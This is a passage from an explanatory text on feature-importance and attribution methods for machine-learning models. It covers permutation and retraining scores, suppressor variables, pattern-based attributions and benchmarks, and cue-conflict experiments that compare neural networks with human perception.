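An analyst can avoid artificial inputs by training a second model without the feature and comparing the two models' errors. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. Without cue 1, the best prediction of x1 is 0.8·x2, which has an error of 0.36. Without cue 2, a new model can still copy cue 1, so its error is 0. These values equal the drop in R² when each cue is left out of a regression.

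Retraining without cue 1 increases prediction error half as much as conditionally permuting it does. Both methods remove the information that cue 2 can't replace, but conditional permutation also adds noise, which the original model uses as if it were real data.

Hooker and colleagues compared four alternatives to unrestricted shuffling on ten simulated datasets of 200 examples: conditional permutation, and training a new model after dropping the feature, shuffling it or replacing it with conditional draws. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, all four methods ranked the features in about the same order for every type of model, and gave these two less importance than when they were uncorrelated. All four methods lower a feature's score when other features can stand in for it, so their agreement doesn't show that the ranking reflects how much a model relies on each feature.

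The choice of method also matters for real data. Hooker and colleagues trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature seemed important under ordinary permutation but unimportant when they shuffled it and trained a new forest. Other features, such as the season, probably carry much of the same information.

#### Near-duplicates and groups

Retraining can hide a cue that the original model used heavily. Suppose the two cues have a correlation of 0.99 and the original model follows rule A. Removing cue 1 and retraining raises the error by only 0.02, because the new model can use cue 2 instead. Removing cue 2 leaves the error unchanged. An analyst who saw only these scores might discard both cues, which would raise the error by 1, the entire variance of the correct answer.

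The solution is to test correlated cues as a group. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) notes that removing one variable at a time misses the high value of the group. Hooker and colleagues say the most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then train a new model. They add that the joint score can't be calculated from the features' individual scores.

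Correlated cues can also be shuffled as a group, without retraining, if each example receives both cues from the same other example. When the cues have a correlation of 0.8 and rule B, which averages them, gives the correct answer, shuffling either cue alone raises rule B's error by 0.5, while shuffling them together raises it by 1.8. Shuffling them together keeps the pairs realistic, and the complete inputs too if the group is unrelated to the remaining features. The analyst has to decide which cues belong together, and can't tell from a group score which of them the model uses.

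### Restricting shuffles with a Gaussian transformation

Shuffling prediction errors can still produce impossible values. If a feature can't exceed 1 and its predicted value is 0.97, adding an error of 0.05 from another example gives 1.02. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose to avoid this by converting the features to a normal distribution first:

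1. Replace each value with the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution.
2. Predict each transformed feature from the others with a flexible regression.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors across examples and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale using the percentiles.

The last step keeps every new value within the feature's observed range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new inputs follow the same distribution as the originals if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that the transformed features follow a multivariate normal distribution. They also propose a version that generates knockoffs of the transformed features.

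They tested both versions on the ten-feature simulation by Hooker and colleagues, with 2,000 examples and 50 repetitions. At a correlation of 0.9, the correct conditional score for features 1 and 2 is about 0.03, compared with 0.17 when they are uncorrelated. Both versions gave scores close to 0.03 for linear regressions and neural networks, but the scores varied more for random forests. Unrestricted shuffling inflated these features' scores for random forests and gave scores near 0.17 for the other two types of model.

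For the linear regressions and networks, this difference isn't evidence that extrapolation went wrong, because a feature with a weight of 1 should score 0.17 if the score measures reliance. The conditional score ranks features 1 and 2 below feature 7, which has half their weight. The simulation gave the features a Gaussian copula, which the method assumes, so the test can't show how well the method works when that assumption fails.

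Their analysis of the Boston Housing data, which describe house prices in 506 areas using 13 features, provides stronger evidence of extrapolation. For a linear regression with interactions, shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the house prices is only 84, so after the shuffle the model did far worse than one that always predicts the average price. With the Gaussian transformation, the error rose by 0.72. The marginal Shapley values for the same model were just as implausible. They credited property tax with 448 for a house worth 8.8, and one of the filled-in inputs produced a prediction of −1000.

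But the knockoff version gave the zoning feature a score of 54, about 75 times the other version's 0.72. The scores should be similar if the features had a Gaussian copula and both versions worked as intended. At least one version therefore probably produced unrealistic inputs, but it's impossible to tell which without knowing the correct score.

The method can also fail completely. Suppose cue 1 equals either cue 2 or its negative, with equal probability. The best prediction of cue 1 from cue 2 is always 0, so the prediction error is cue 1 itself, and the method shuffles cue 1 without restriction.

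Borgonovo and colleagues also compare the distribution of a model's predictions before and after shuffling. This check doesn't depend on a Gaussian copula and works with any form of permutation. Extreme predictions that appear only after shuffling suggest that the model is extrapolating.

### Small steps instead of shuffles

Zhu and Apley's method is meant to measure how much a model relies on a cue without using unrealistic inputs. It divides the cue's range into narrow intervals. For each example, it runs the model with the cue at the top and bottom of its interval, leaves the other cues unchanged, and records the difference in output. It then averages the differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right to produce a curve called an accumulated local effects plot. The cue's importance score is the variance of the curve's height across the examples.

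Under rule A, the curve for cue 1 is a straight line with a slope of 1 and the curve for cue 2 is flat, so the scores are 1 and 0 at any correlation below 1. When cues interact, averaging can cancel their effects, so Zhu and Apley also propose a version that follows many separate paths through the data.

The steps must be small compared with how much the cue varies when the others are fixed. At a correlation of 0.99, that variation has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so the method needs very narrow intervals and enough examples to fill them. Borgonovo and colleagues tried two scores of their own based on the same kind of plot and found them sensitive to the choice of intervals. In the ten-feature simulation, one was far from the conditional score. The other gave features 1 to 5 equal importance despite the correlation, as Zhu and Apley want.

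### The trained model, the data or a different model

The table compares the methods for rule A and for the network from the LIME example. The correct answer is x1, the correlation is 0.8, and cue 1's score comes first. The scales differ, so scores can only be meaningfully compared within a row.

| Method | Rule A | Network | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted permutation | 2 and 0 | 1.08 and 1.14 | The trained model, including on off-distribution inputs |
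| Small steps | 1 and 0 | 0.96 and 0 | The trained model near natural inputs |
| Conditional permutation | 0.72 and 0 | 0.71 and 0 | The trained model's use of information unique to the cue |
| Knockoffs | 0.80 and 0 | 0.79 and 0 | The trained model's use of information unique to the cue |
| Training without the cue | 0.36 and 0 | 0.35 and −0.01 | The data, as used by a different model |

The score of −0.01 means that a new model trained without cue 2 would do slightly better than the original network, which sometimes errs by copying that cue.

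*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) proposes removing the effect of correlation from the retraining score by estimating what the score would have been if the feature had been independent of the others. For cue 1 in this example, that value is 1. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that unrestricted permutation gives twice this value when the model predicts perfectly and the error is squared. Both measures therefore depend on responses to combinations of cues that may be missing from the data. *Feature Importance* (2023) concludes that the importance of a feature can't be estimated when it is perfectly correlated with the others.

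A doctor deciding whether to stop measuring a biomarker should use the retraining score, because the remaining biomarkers may supply the same information. But if the laboratory starts reporting wrong values for that biomarker while a trained model is in use, the retraining score could dangerously understate the harm. The model would keep using the wrong values, and its predictions could be much worse even if another input were a perfect substitute.

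## Features that help a decision but carry no signal

A suppressor is a feature that has no statistical relation to the correct answer but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose the correct answer y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and d is random noise unrelated to y. One sensor records the answer plus the noise, and another records only the noise:

x1 = y + d

x2 = d

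The rule x1 − x2 is always right. It gives x2 a weight of −1, although x2 by itself says nothing about y.

If d is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4/3, the two features have a correlation of 0.8, as in the two-cue example. Guessing y from the sign of x1 works 77% of the time, and guessing from x2 works half the time. But x2 helps once x1 is known. If x1 is 0.5, then either y is 1 and d is −0.5, or y is −1 and d is 1.5, and x2 shows which. Statisticians call x1 a collider because both y and d influence it.

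The suppressor helps the decision but carries no signal. This is nearly the opposite of cue 2 under rule A, which copies cue 1 and ignores cue 2. In both columns of the table, the rule's output equals the correct answer.

| Measure | Cue 2 under rule A | Suppressor x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output per standard deviation | 0 | −1.33 |
| R² of the feature alone | 0.64 | 0 |
| R² added to the other feature | 0 | 0.64 |
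| LMG share | 0.32 | 0.32 |

LMG averages the second and third rows, so it gives the same share to a feature the rule never uses and to one it requires.

Suppressors also occur in real data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model needs the patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual. The large breakfast in Martin and Haufe's diabetes example works in the same way. In photographs, background pixels may help a network correct for the lighting.

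### Weights and patterns

In a 2014 paper on brain imaging, Stefan Haufe and six co-authors distinguished the weights that extract a signal from the pattern that shows where the signal is. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, summarise the argument. A backward model combines the features into an estimate of the signal, here ŷ = x1 − x2. A forward model describes how much of the signal each feature contains:

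x1 = a1·ŷ + remainder

x2 = a2·ŷ + remainder

The numbers a1 and a2 form the pattern. For a single output, the formula is

a = Cov(x)·w / Var(ŷ)

where w is the list of weights and Cov(x) is the table of the features' variances and covariances. In the sensor example, x1 has a variance of 2.78, x2 has a variance of 1.78, and their covariance is also 1.78. The output has a variance of 1, so

a1 = 2.78 × 1 + 1.78 × (−1) = 1

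a2 = 1.78 × 1 + 1.78 × (−1) = 0

The weights are (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). A model that estimates several signals at once has a matrix of weights W, and the formula becomes A = Σx·W·Σs⁻¹, where Σx is the covariance matrix of the features and Σs is the covariance matrix of the estimated signals.

Neuroscientists use this conversion when they predict behaviour or decisions from brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that the raw weights often highlight sources with no relevant neural signal, because the decoder uses those sources to cancel noise. A researcher who maps the raw weights could therefore look in the wrong part of the brain.

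But each entry in a pattern is the slope from regressing one feature on the model's output, so it measures their association without adjusting for the other features, not how much the model relies on that feature. For rule A, the pattern is (1, 0.8), so the second cue has a large entry even though the rule doesn't use it.

The pattern also depends on how well the model fits. With least-squares weights and plenty of data, Cov(x)·w equals the covariance of each feature with the correct answer, so a suppressor gets zero. A poorer model can give a suppressor a nonzero value. For example, if a model outputs x1, the pattern is (1, 0.64), so x2 gets credit even though the model doesn't use it and x2 is unrelated to the answer.

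### Gradients, integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Many attribution methods for neural networks start from the gradient, which is the list of the output's slopes with respect to each input feature. An image classifier has one slope per pixel, and a map of these slopes is called a saliency map. In a weighted sum, each feature's slope is its weight, whatever the input, so the gradient of the rule x1 − x2 is (1, −1).

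Integrated gradients multiplies a feature's average slope between the baseline and the input by the distance that the feature moved:

credit of feature j = (xj − baseline value of j) × average slope for j

In a linear model the slope is constant, so averaging it changes nothing, and each feature's credit is its weight times its distance from the baseline. If y is 1 and d is 2, the input is (3, 2). With a baseline of (0, 0), x1 gets a credit of 3 and x2 gets −2. The credits add up to the output of 1, but two units of x1's credit come from the noise d, which x2 removes.

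Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the network's output as the total relevance and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer according to how much each contributed. It repeats this until it reaches the input. A linear model has only one layer, and each feature's contribution is its weight times its value, so the input (3, 2) again gives 3 and −2.

A generalisation called deep Taylor decomposition measures contributions from a reference input, known as the root point. Kindermans and colleagues noticed in 2018 that using the noise itself as the root point recovers the pattern. For the input (3, 2), the noise is (2, 2), and the difference of (1, 0) gives x1 all the credit. Their method, PatternAttribution, multiplies each weight by its pattern value, which also gives 1 and 0. This requires a good estimate of the noise. In more complex networks, different root points can produce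 almost any explanation, according to Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. (XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence.)

### Which methods give the suppressor credit

Wilming and colleagues derived what a range of methods do with a suppressor. In their version of the problem, the noise in the two features is normally distributed and correlated but need not be identical. If the noise has standard deviations s1 and s2 and a correlation of c, the most accurate classifier gives the features weights in the ratio

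1 : −c·s1/s2

The suppressor gets a nonzero weight whenever the noise is correlated. The table shows the results of applying the methods to the simpler sensor example. Methods that explain a single decision use the input (3, 2).

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, marginal Shapley values | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Rise in error when the weight is set to zero | 2.78 | 1.78 |
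| Permutation importance | 5.56 | 3.56 |
| Shapley shares of R², refitting each subset | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Shares of R², keeping the full model's weights | 1 | 0 |
| FIRM | 0.62 | 0 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

LIME also assigns importance to the suppressor, because its local regression approximately reproduces the slopes. Counterfactual explanations do too, because they find the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision. The nearest point on the boundary to (3, 2) is (2.5, 2.5), so the explanation changes both features, even though changing x2 in the real world could not change y.

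Conditional Shapley values for the suppressor vary greatly between inputs. For example, if y is 1 and d is −2, the input is (−1, −2), and someone who knew only x1 would probably guess wrong. The values are then 0.25 for x1 and 0.75 for x2.

The feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) is the standard deviation of the model's average output across the values of a feature. In the sensor example, the average output is 0 for every value of x2, so the FIRM of x2 is 0 and a plot of the averages, called an M-plot, is flat. A partial dependence plot fixes x2 and averages the output over all the x1 values in the dataset. This breaks the correlation between x1 and x2, so the plot shows a line with a slope of −1.

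The methods that give a suppressor zero all relate the output or the correct answer to one feature at a time, and a suppressor has no such relation. Wilming and colleagues attribute the zeros to methods that take account of the correlations in the training data, but that can't fully explain them, because conditional Shapley values also use those correlations and still give a suppressor credit. The R² version that keeps the full model's weights is Hoffman's measure, which multiplies each standardised weight by the feature's correlation with the answer, so x2 gets zero. Refitting the model for each subset gives x2 credit for what it adds to x1.

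Martin and Haufe point out that looking at features one at a time misses those that matter only in combination, such as the two coin flips in the earlier example.

Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't reliably remove suppressors either. Wilming and colleagues give a case in which the suppressor's weight is 0.90 and the informative feature's is 0.44. This ranking depends on units, since standardising the features changes the weights to 0.35 and 0.62. But a suppressor can also rank first among standardised features if it removes noise from several others at once. Suppose two sensors both record y + d, each with a tiny amount of its own noise. The best rule averages them and subtracts the suppressor, x2, which gives standardised weights of about 0.83, 0.83 and −1.33.

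### Image benchmarks with a known answer

Researchers have also built artificial images to test attribution methods on trained networks. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes an early linear version from 2022, with images of 8 by 8 pixels. Two blobs on the left carried the class signal, and two blobs along the top carried an unrelated distractor. The patterns overlapped in the top left corner, so a model could use the blob in the top right to subtract the distractor from that corner, as x2 cleans x1.

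Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended this approach to problems that a linear model can't solve. The images contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, against a noisy background. There are four kinds of task:

- Linear: a T near the top left indicates one class and an L near the bottom right indicates the other.
- Multiplicative: the same shapes scale the background noise instead of being added to it.
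- Moved and rotated: the T or L can appear anywhere, in any of four orientations.
- XOR: both shapes appear, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether they match.

The background can be independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel just outside a shape reveals some of the noise inside it and acts as a suppressor. By the benchmark's standard, an ideal explanation highlights only the pixels of the shapes.

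Popular attribution methods often did not perform significantly better than random scores or edge detection. An edge detector uses only the image and no information about the network, so a method that does no better provides little evidence that it has explained the network's decision.

However, a method can score low on this benchmark either because it highlights pixels that the network doesn't use or because it correctly highlights background pixels that the network uses to remove noise. A network may also use only some of the pixels in a shape, so several of the scoring measures penalise missing pixels less than extra ones.

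### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues developed PatternLocal to extend the pattern formula to nonlinear models and single decisions. It works as follows:

1. Simplify the input if necessary, for example by dividing an image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Fit a linear surrogate around the input with LIME or a similar method.
3. Run the surrogate on real training examples, and give more weight to those near the input.
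4. Regress each feature on the surrogate's output across these weighted examples, with a penalty λ for large coefficients.

With a ridge penalty, the credit of feature j is

aj = Cov(xj, surrogate output) / (Var(surrogate output) + λ)

The regression in the fourth step uses the surrogate's output instead of the correct answer because the aim is to explain the model, not the task.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with two independent signals, s1 and s2, and noise d:

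x1 = s1 + d

x2 = s2 − d

x3 = d

The class depends on whether s1·s2 is positive. The model can recover this product as (x1 − x3)·(x2 + x3), so x3 is a suppressor. Where s1 is 1 and s2 is −1, the product's slopes with respect to x1, x2 and x3 are −1, 1 and 2, and the suppressor's is the largest. PatternLocal gives the three features credit in the proportions −1, 1 and 0, with none for the suppressor.

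The suppressor's credit is exactly zero if the features have the same covariances near the input as in the whole dataset. A narrow neighbourhood changes these covariances, because its examples have similar values of every feature. Suppose s1, s2 and d are normally distributed with a variance of 1, there is no penalty, and an example's weight is e^(−distance²/2h²). With h = 3, the suppressor gets a fifth as much credit as either informative feature. With h = 1 it gets the same amount, and as h approaches 0 its credit approaches twice that of either informative feature, the same ratio as in the slopes. A user therefore has to choose between a neighbourhood small enough for the linear surrogate to be accurate and one large enough to preserve the noise correlations.

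#### Results

Gjølbye and colleagues compared PatternLocal with eight other methods: LIME, five based on gradients or similar backward calculations, and two edge detectors. They trained networks on XAI-TRIS images and analysed the networks that reached at least 90% accuracy. PatternLocal outperformed the other methods in the XOR task and in most comparisons with moved and rotated shapes. When the shapes were moved against smoothed noise, it was no better than the edge detectors and sometimes worse. In a smaller XOR test, the other methods got worse as smoothed noise replaced independent noise, while PatternLocal remained stable.

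In the second test, a network had to classify artificial lesions in 7,500 brain scan images as regular or irregular in shape. One measure was the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that credit would have to move to match the true lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. The other was the share of credit outside the lesions. Lower values are better for both. The table shows the results for all credits and for only those above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

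| Method | Distance, all | Share outside, all | Distance, above 0.9 | Share outside, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |

PatternLocal ranked eighth of the nine methods on both measures when all credits were counted. Gjølbye and colleagues consider it more realistic to compare only credits above 0.9, because users often look only at the most important regions. In that comparison, PatternLocal had the shortest distance, but all five gradient-type methods placed a smaller share of their credit outside the lesions. The results of those five methods varied enormously between images. Most of PatternLocal's credit above 0.9 also fell outside the lesions, partly because a superpixel is a patch that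 can include healthy tissue as well as part of a lesion.

The tuning also means that users should expect worse results than those reported. The researchers chose each method's settings by comparing its explanations of validation images with the true locations, which are unknown in real applications. PatternLocal had four settings to adjust, while the edge detectors and three of the gradient-type methods had none.

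PatternLocal also needs representative training data near the input, which may be unavailable for privacy reasons. The images must be aligned, so that a given position represents roughly the same thing in each. This is usually true of brain scans but often not of ordinary photographs.

### Is the credit a false positive?

Haufe and colleagues regard credit to a suppressor as a false positive. They propose the statistical association property, which requires that a feature get nonzero credit only if it is statistically related to the target. They base their argument on how people use attributions. A doctor who sees which symptoms led to a diagnosis of flu may compare them with medical knowledge before deciding whether to trust the model. Scientists use attributions to look for new associations, and others use them to find something to change to improve an outcome. A suppressor misleads all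 of them if they take its credit as evidence of a link to the target.

Others argue that an attribution should describe the model. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) treats these methods as descriptions of the model's decision function. Its tests alter the data so that a model can't achieve high accuracy without certain features, then check whether those features get credit. By that standard, a score of zero for x2 would be the mistake, since no rule can exceed 77% accuracy without it. Chen and colleagues also consider attributions that are true to the model the best choice for most applications of explainable AI.

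An axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for integrated gradients leads to the same conclusion. Under this axiom, if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and the model gives different outputs for them, that feature must get credit. The inputs (3, 2) and (3, 3) differ only in x2, and the rule gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so x2 must get credit.

Both arguments are sound, because one concerns information about the target and the other concerns reliance. Neither score measures the effect of a change in the world. If the noise d increases by one unit, both sensors record the increase and the output stays the same, but changing only the recorded value of x2 changes the output. Sarpong and Commey consider confusion between attribution and causal effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

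The statistical association property is too strict as a general requirement, even for people who want to learn about the target. It would rule out crediting either coin flip, although the two flips together determine the answer. The XOR task in XAI-TRIS has the same structure. Each shape is equally likely to be bright or dark in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class. The benchmark still counts the shapes as important, and rightly so.

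The defence based on reliance also doesn't justify crediting features that the model ignores. Haufe and colleagues cite a controlled study in which attribution methods mainly highlighted visually striking features, even ones that were absent from the training images, and such credit is wrong on either view.

#### A clinician and a developer

If an attribution highlights age in the model that predicts disease from blood pressure and age, a clinician shouldn't conclude that age is a risk factor, or that the model is faulty for using a feature with no link to the disease. A pattern or a plain association would show the clinician which features are related to the disease. To decide which values to check before trusting a prediction, the clinician needs to know how much the model relies on each feature, because an error in a feature it relies on can change the prediction. In the sensor example,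 recording x2 more than one unit too high turns a correct answer of 1 into −1.

An image classifier that relies on a watermark may be using it as a shortcut if the watermark is more common in one class. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a watermark can also get credit purely as a suppressor, which isn't shortcut learning. To distinguish the two, a developer can start by checking whether the watermark is related to the class in the training data. If it isn't, removing it may make the classifier worse, just as removing x2 lowers accuracy from 100% to 77%.

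The developer still needs to know about the suppressor, because it helps only while the noise in the two features stays correlated. If x2 started to record unrelated noise of the same size, the accuracy of x1 − x2 would fall to 70%, below that of x1 alone. A pattern calculated from the training data would not reveal this risk, because it assigns x2 a score of zero.

The same distinction matters when a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. Haufe and colleagues note that the model may be using the attribute to predict job performance or to remove an irrelevant influence from another feature. Suppose x1 is a test score that reflects both ability y and a bias d linked to the attribute, and x2 measures that bias. The output x1 − x2 is unrelated to the bias. If the developer deleted x2 and used x1 alone, the output would have a correlation of 0.8 with the bias. But a regulator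 who requires that changing a candidate's recorded sex never changes the decision would still object to the model that uses x2, and would need a measure of reliance to detect the problem.

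## Human cue experiments run on networks

The most direct way to find out whether a network relies on a cue is to change the cue and run the network again. Psychologists do the same with people, and their experiments need only stimuli and responses, so researchers can run them on networks with few changes. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, review many comparisons of people and networks at quickly recognising objects in photographs. They consider networks promising but not yet adequate models of how people do this task. In their view, a good model should match human accuracy, do well and badly on the same images as people, and help to explain how people recognise objects.

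A network can complete far more trials than a person. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), participants needed 47 minutes to classify 1,280 images. At that pace, a million images would take more than 600 hours. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (Borji and Lin, 2019) ran a million small images through a network in about two minutes. An experimenter can also set every pixel of an image or every moment of a sound. The network can even be retrained with different senses or in a different environment, which would be impossible or unethical with people.

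### Classification images from random noise

Reverse correlation can also treat every pixel of an image as a separate cue. The experimenter feeds the network images of pure noise, in which each pixel varies independently, and averages the images that the network assigns to each category. Each average is a classification image, an estimate of the pattern of light and dark pixels that leads the network to that category.

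Borji and Lin applied this method to a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, using a million noise images of 28 by 28 pixels. The averages of the images classified as 0 to 7 clearly resembled those digits, but the network classified most of the noise as 8. When they fed the average for 8 back into the network, it was classified as 2. This couldn't happen in a network that only compared weighted sums of the pixels, because an average of images from one category would always fall into that category.

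A classification image can look convincing and still describe the decision rule badly. To see how much of the rule the images captured, Borji and Lin used them as templates for classifying real digits. They assigned each digit to the template with which it had the largest sum of pixel-by-pixel products. This was right 25.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Templates from a logistic regression were right 47.6% of the time, although they didn't look like digits to people.

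Noise that contains faint digit-like structure raised the network's figure to 35.5%. But the pixels in such noise are correlated, so a simple average can again highlight pixels the network doesn't use. The method also worked poorly for photographs. A large network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, assigned none of a million structured noise images to 564 of the categories. The templates were right 0.18% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

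### Five listening experiments on a pitch network

In *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus*, Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021) ran established pitch experiments on networks. Pitch corresponds to a sound's fundamental frequency, the rate at which its waveform repeats. A voice with a fundamental frequency of 200 hertz also contains harmonics at 400 hertz, 600 hertz and so on.

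The ear provides two kinds of cue to a sound's fundamental frequency. Different frequencies excite different places along the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, and nerve fibres also fire in time with the sound. These place and timing cues normally agree, so it is hard to tell from natural sounds which one a listener uses.

The researchers trained networks to estimate the fundamental frequency of short clips of speech and musical instruments in background noise. The networks received simulated signals from 100 auditory nerve fibres instead of the sound itself. The researchers tried 400 network designs and selected the ten that estimated the fundamental frequency of natural sounds best. They then tested these ten networks with artificial tones from five experiments on people, which were not in the training data, and averaged the results.

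| Change to the tone | Effect on people | Effect on the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the low harmonics | Small pitch differences become harder to detect | Same, but the change comes at a somewhat lower harmonic |
| Change the relative timing of the harmonics | Matters only if the low harmonics are missing | Same |
| Raise every harmonic by the same number of hertz | Shifts the pitch if low harmonics are present | Same |
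| Mistune one low harmonic slightly | Shifts the pitch | Same, but the shift is smaller |
| Present the timing of a low tone at a high-frequency place in the cochlea | Pitch differences become harder to detect than with a pure tone | Same |

The last experiment puts timing and place cues in conflict, and its result suggests that for both networks and people, timing helps only when it occurs at the usual place. The researchers didn't fit the networks to human data, so agreement between networks and people in five different experiments is good evidence that they rely on similar cues. In four of the five, the network designs that estimated natural sounds more accurately also behaved more like people.

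Saddler and colleagues also trained new networks with altered simulated ears or training sounds. Their results resembled human results only when the simulated nerve preserved precise timing and the training sounds were natural. This helps explain why people hear pitch as they do. But a retrained network can learn a different rule, just as a model trained without a feature can use a substitute. These tests therefore measure what information is useful rather than what the original network relied on.

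### Cue conflict between shape and texture

Geirhos and colleagues used conflicting cues to compare how people and networks recognise objects. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 images of textures, such as elephant skin. They chose only images that four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classified correctly. They then used an algorithm called style transfer to redraw the objects with textures from other categories, producing 1,280 images such as a cat with elephant skin.

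Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 categories. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The four networks classified the same images. The score was

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture didn't count. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

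The researchers had also tried removing texture by showing silhouettes and line drawings. Networks recognised these much less well than people did, but they might have failed only because such pictures look nothing like the photographs in the training data. The researchers used style transfer to try to keep the images closer to natural ones.

To find out where the preference for texture came from, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the original photographs. The architecture therefore can't have forced the network to prefer texture.

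They also tested a network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels and had no information about how the patches were arranged. On ordinary photographs, the correct category was among its top five answers 70% of the time, so local patterns are enough to classify much of ImageNet. When the network was trained and tested on the repainted images, the figure was only 10%.

### What the shape-bias ratio leaves out

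When two cues conflict, which one determines the answer depends on the strength of the cues as well as on the decision rule. Suppose a network answers "yes" when 0.6·x1 + 0.4·x2 is positive. For the input (1, −1), the sum is 0.2, so the answer follows cue 1. For the input (1, −2), the same weights give −0.2, so the answer follows cue 2.

Burgert and colleagues argue that the images of Geirhos and colleagues gave texture this kind of advantage. Style transfer spread the texture over the whole image, while the shape occupied only part of it. It also carried over colours and pieces of contour from the texture's source. People may have been biased toward shape, because the buttons they clicked showed category icons, which mainly convey shape.

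Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested whether people could recognise both cues. They asked 88 people to name the shape in some of the images and the texture in others. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.73 for shape but 0.29 for texture. On Kim and colleagues' own images, it was 0.98 for shape and 0.79 for texture. Participants in the original experiment had recognised almost all the textures before style transfer, so their preference for shape may partly reflect that style transfer made the textures harder to recognise.

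The ratio also doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that names them in 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues stored the networks' weights with less and less numerical precision, the networks' shape bias rose, even though they became less accurate on ordinary photographs and worse at recognising both shape and texture on the new images.

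The set of permitted answers also affects the measured shape bias. Kim and colleagues tested a range of convolutional networks. When the networks could choose from all their categories, their top answer matched the shape in an average of 4% of the original images and the texture in 21%. With a restricted set of categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, the shape bias, or the share of shape matches among answers that matched either cue, is 16% with all categories and 40% with the restricted set. In both cases, at least half the answers matched neither cue and would not affect the ratio.

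Kim and colleagues propose measuring sensitivity to shape and texture separately. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry. They collected 300 images for each and processed them to isolate the relevant cue. A network's score for an image is 1 divided by the rank of the correct category among all its answers, so it gets 1 for first place and 1/2 for second. The network's shape sensitivity is its average score on the shape images, and its texture sensitivity is its average score on the texture images.

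With these images, texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined sensitivity, while the original cue-conflict images gave it a texture preference of 0.77. The 0.49 score doesn't show that ResNet-50 gives the two cues equal weight, because the shape and texture images belong to different categories. A balanced score could just mean that the chosen hourglasses were about as easy to recognise as the chosen strawberries. Sensitivity scores are useful for comparing networks on the same cue, but they can't predict which cue a network will follow when the two conflict.

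### Suppressing one cue at a time

In the suppression experiment by Burgert and colleagues, twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs, either unchanged or with one of four alterations:

- Coarse shuffling cuts the image into a 3 by 3 grid and rearranges the pieces, which disrupts the overall shape.
- Fine shuffling does the same with a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up local shape.
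- Smoothing removes fine texture but keeps the main edges.
- Greyscale conversion removes colour.

The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a network trained to match images with their captions.

| | Coarse shuffling | Fine shuffling | Smoothing | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
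| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

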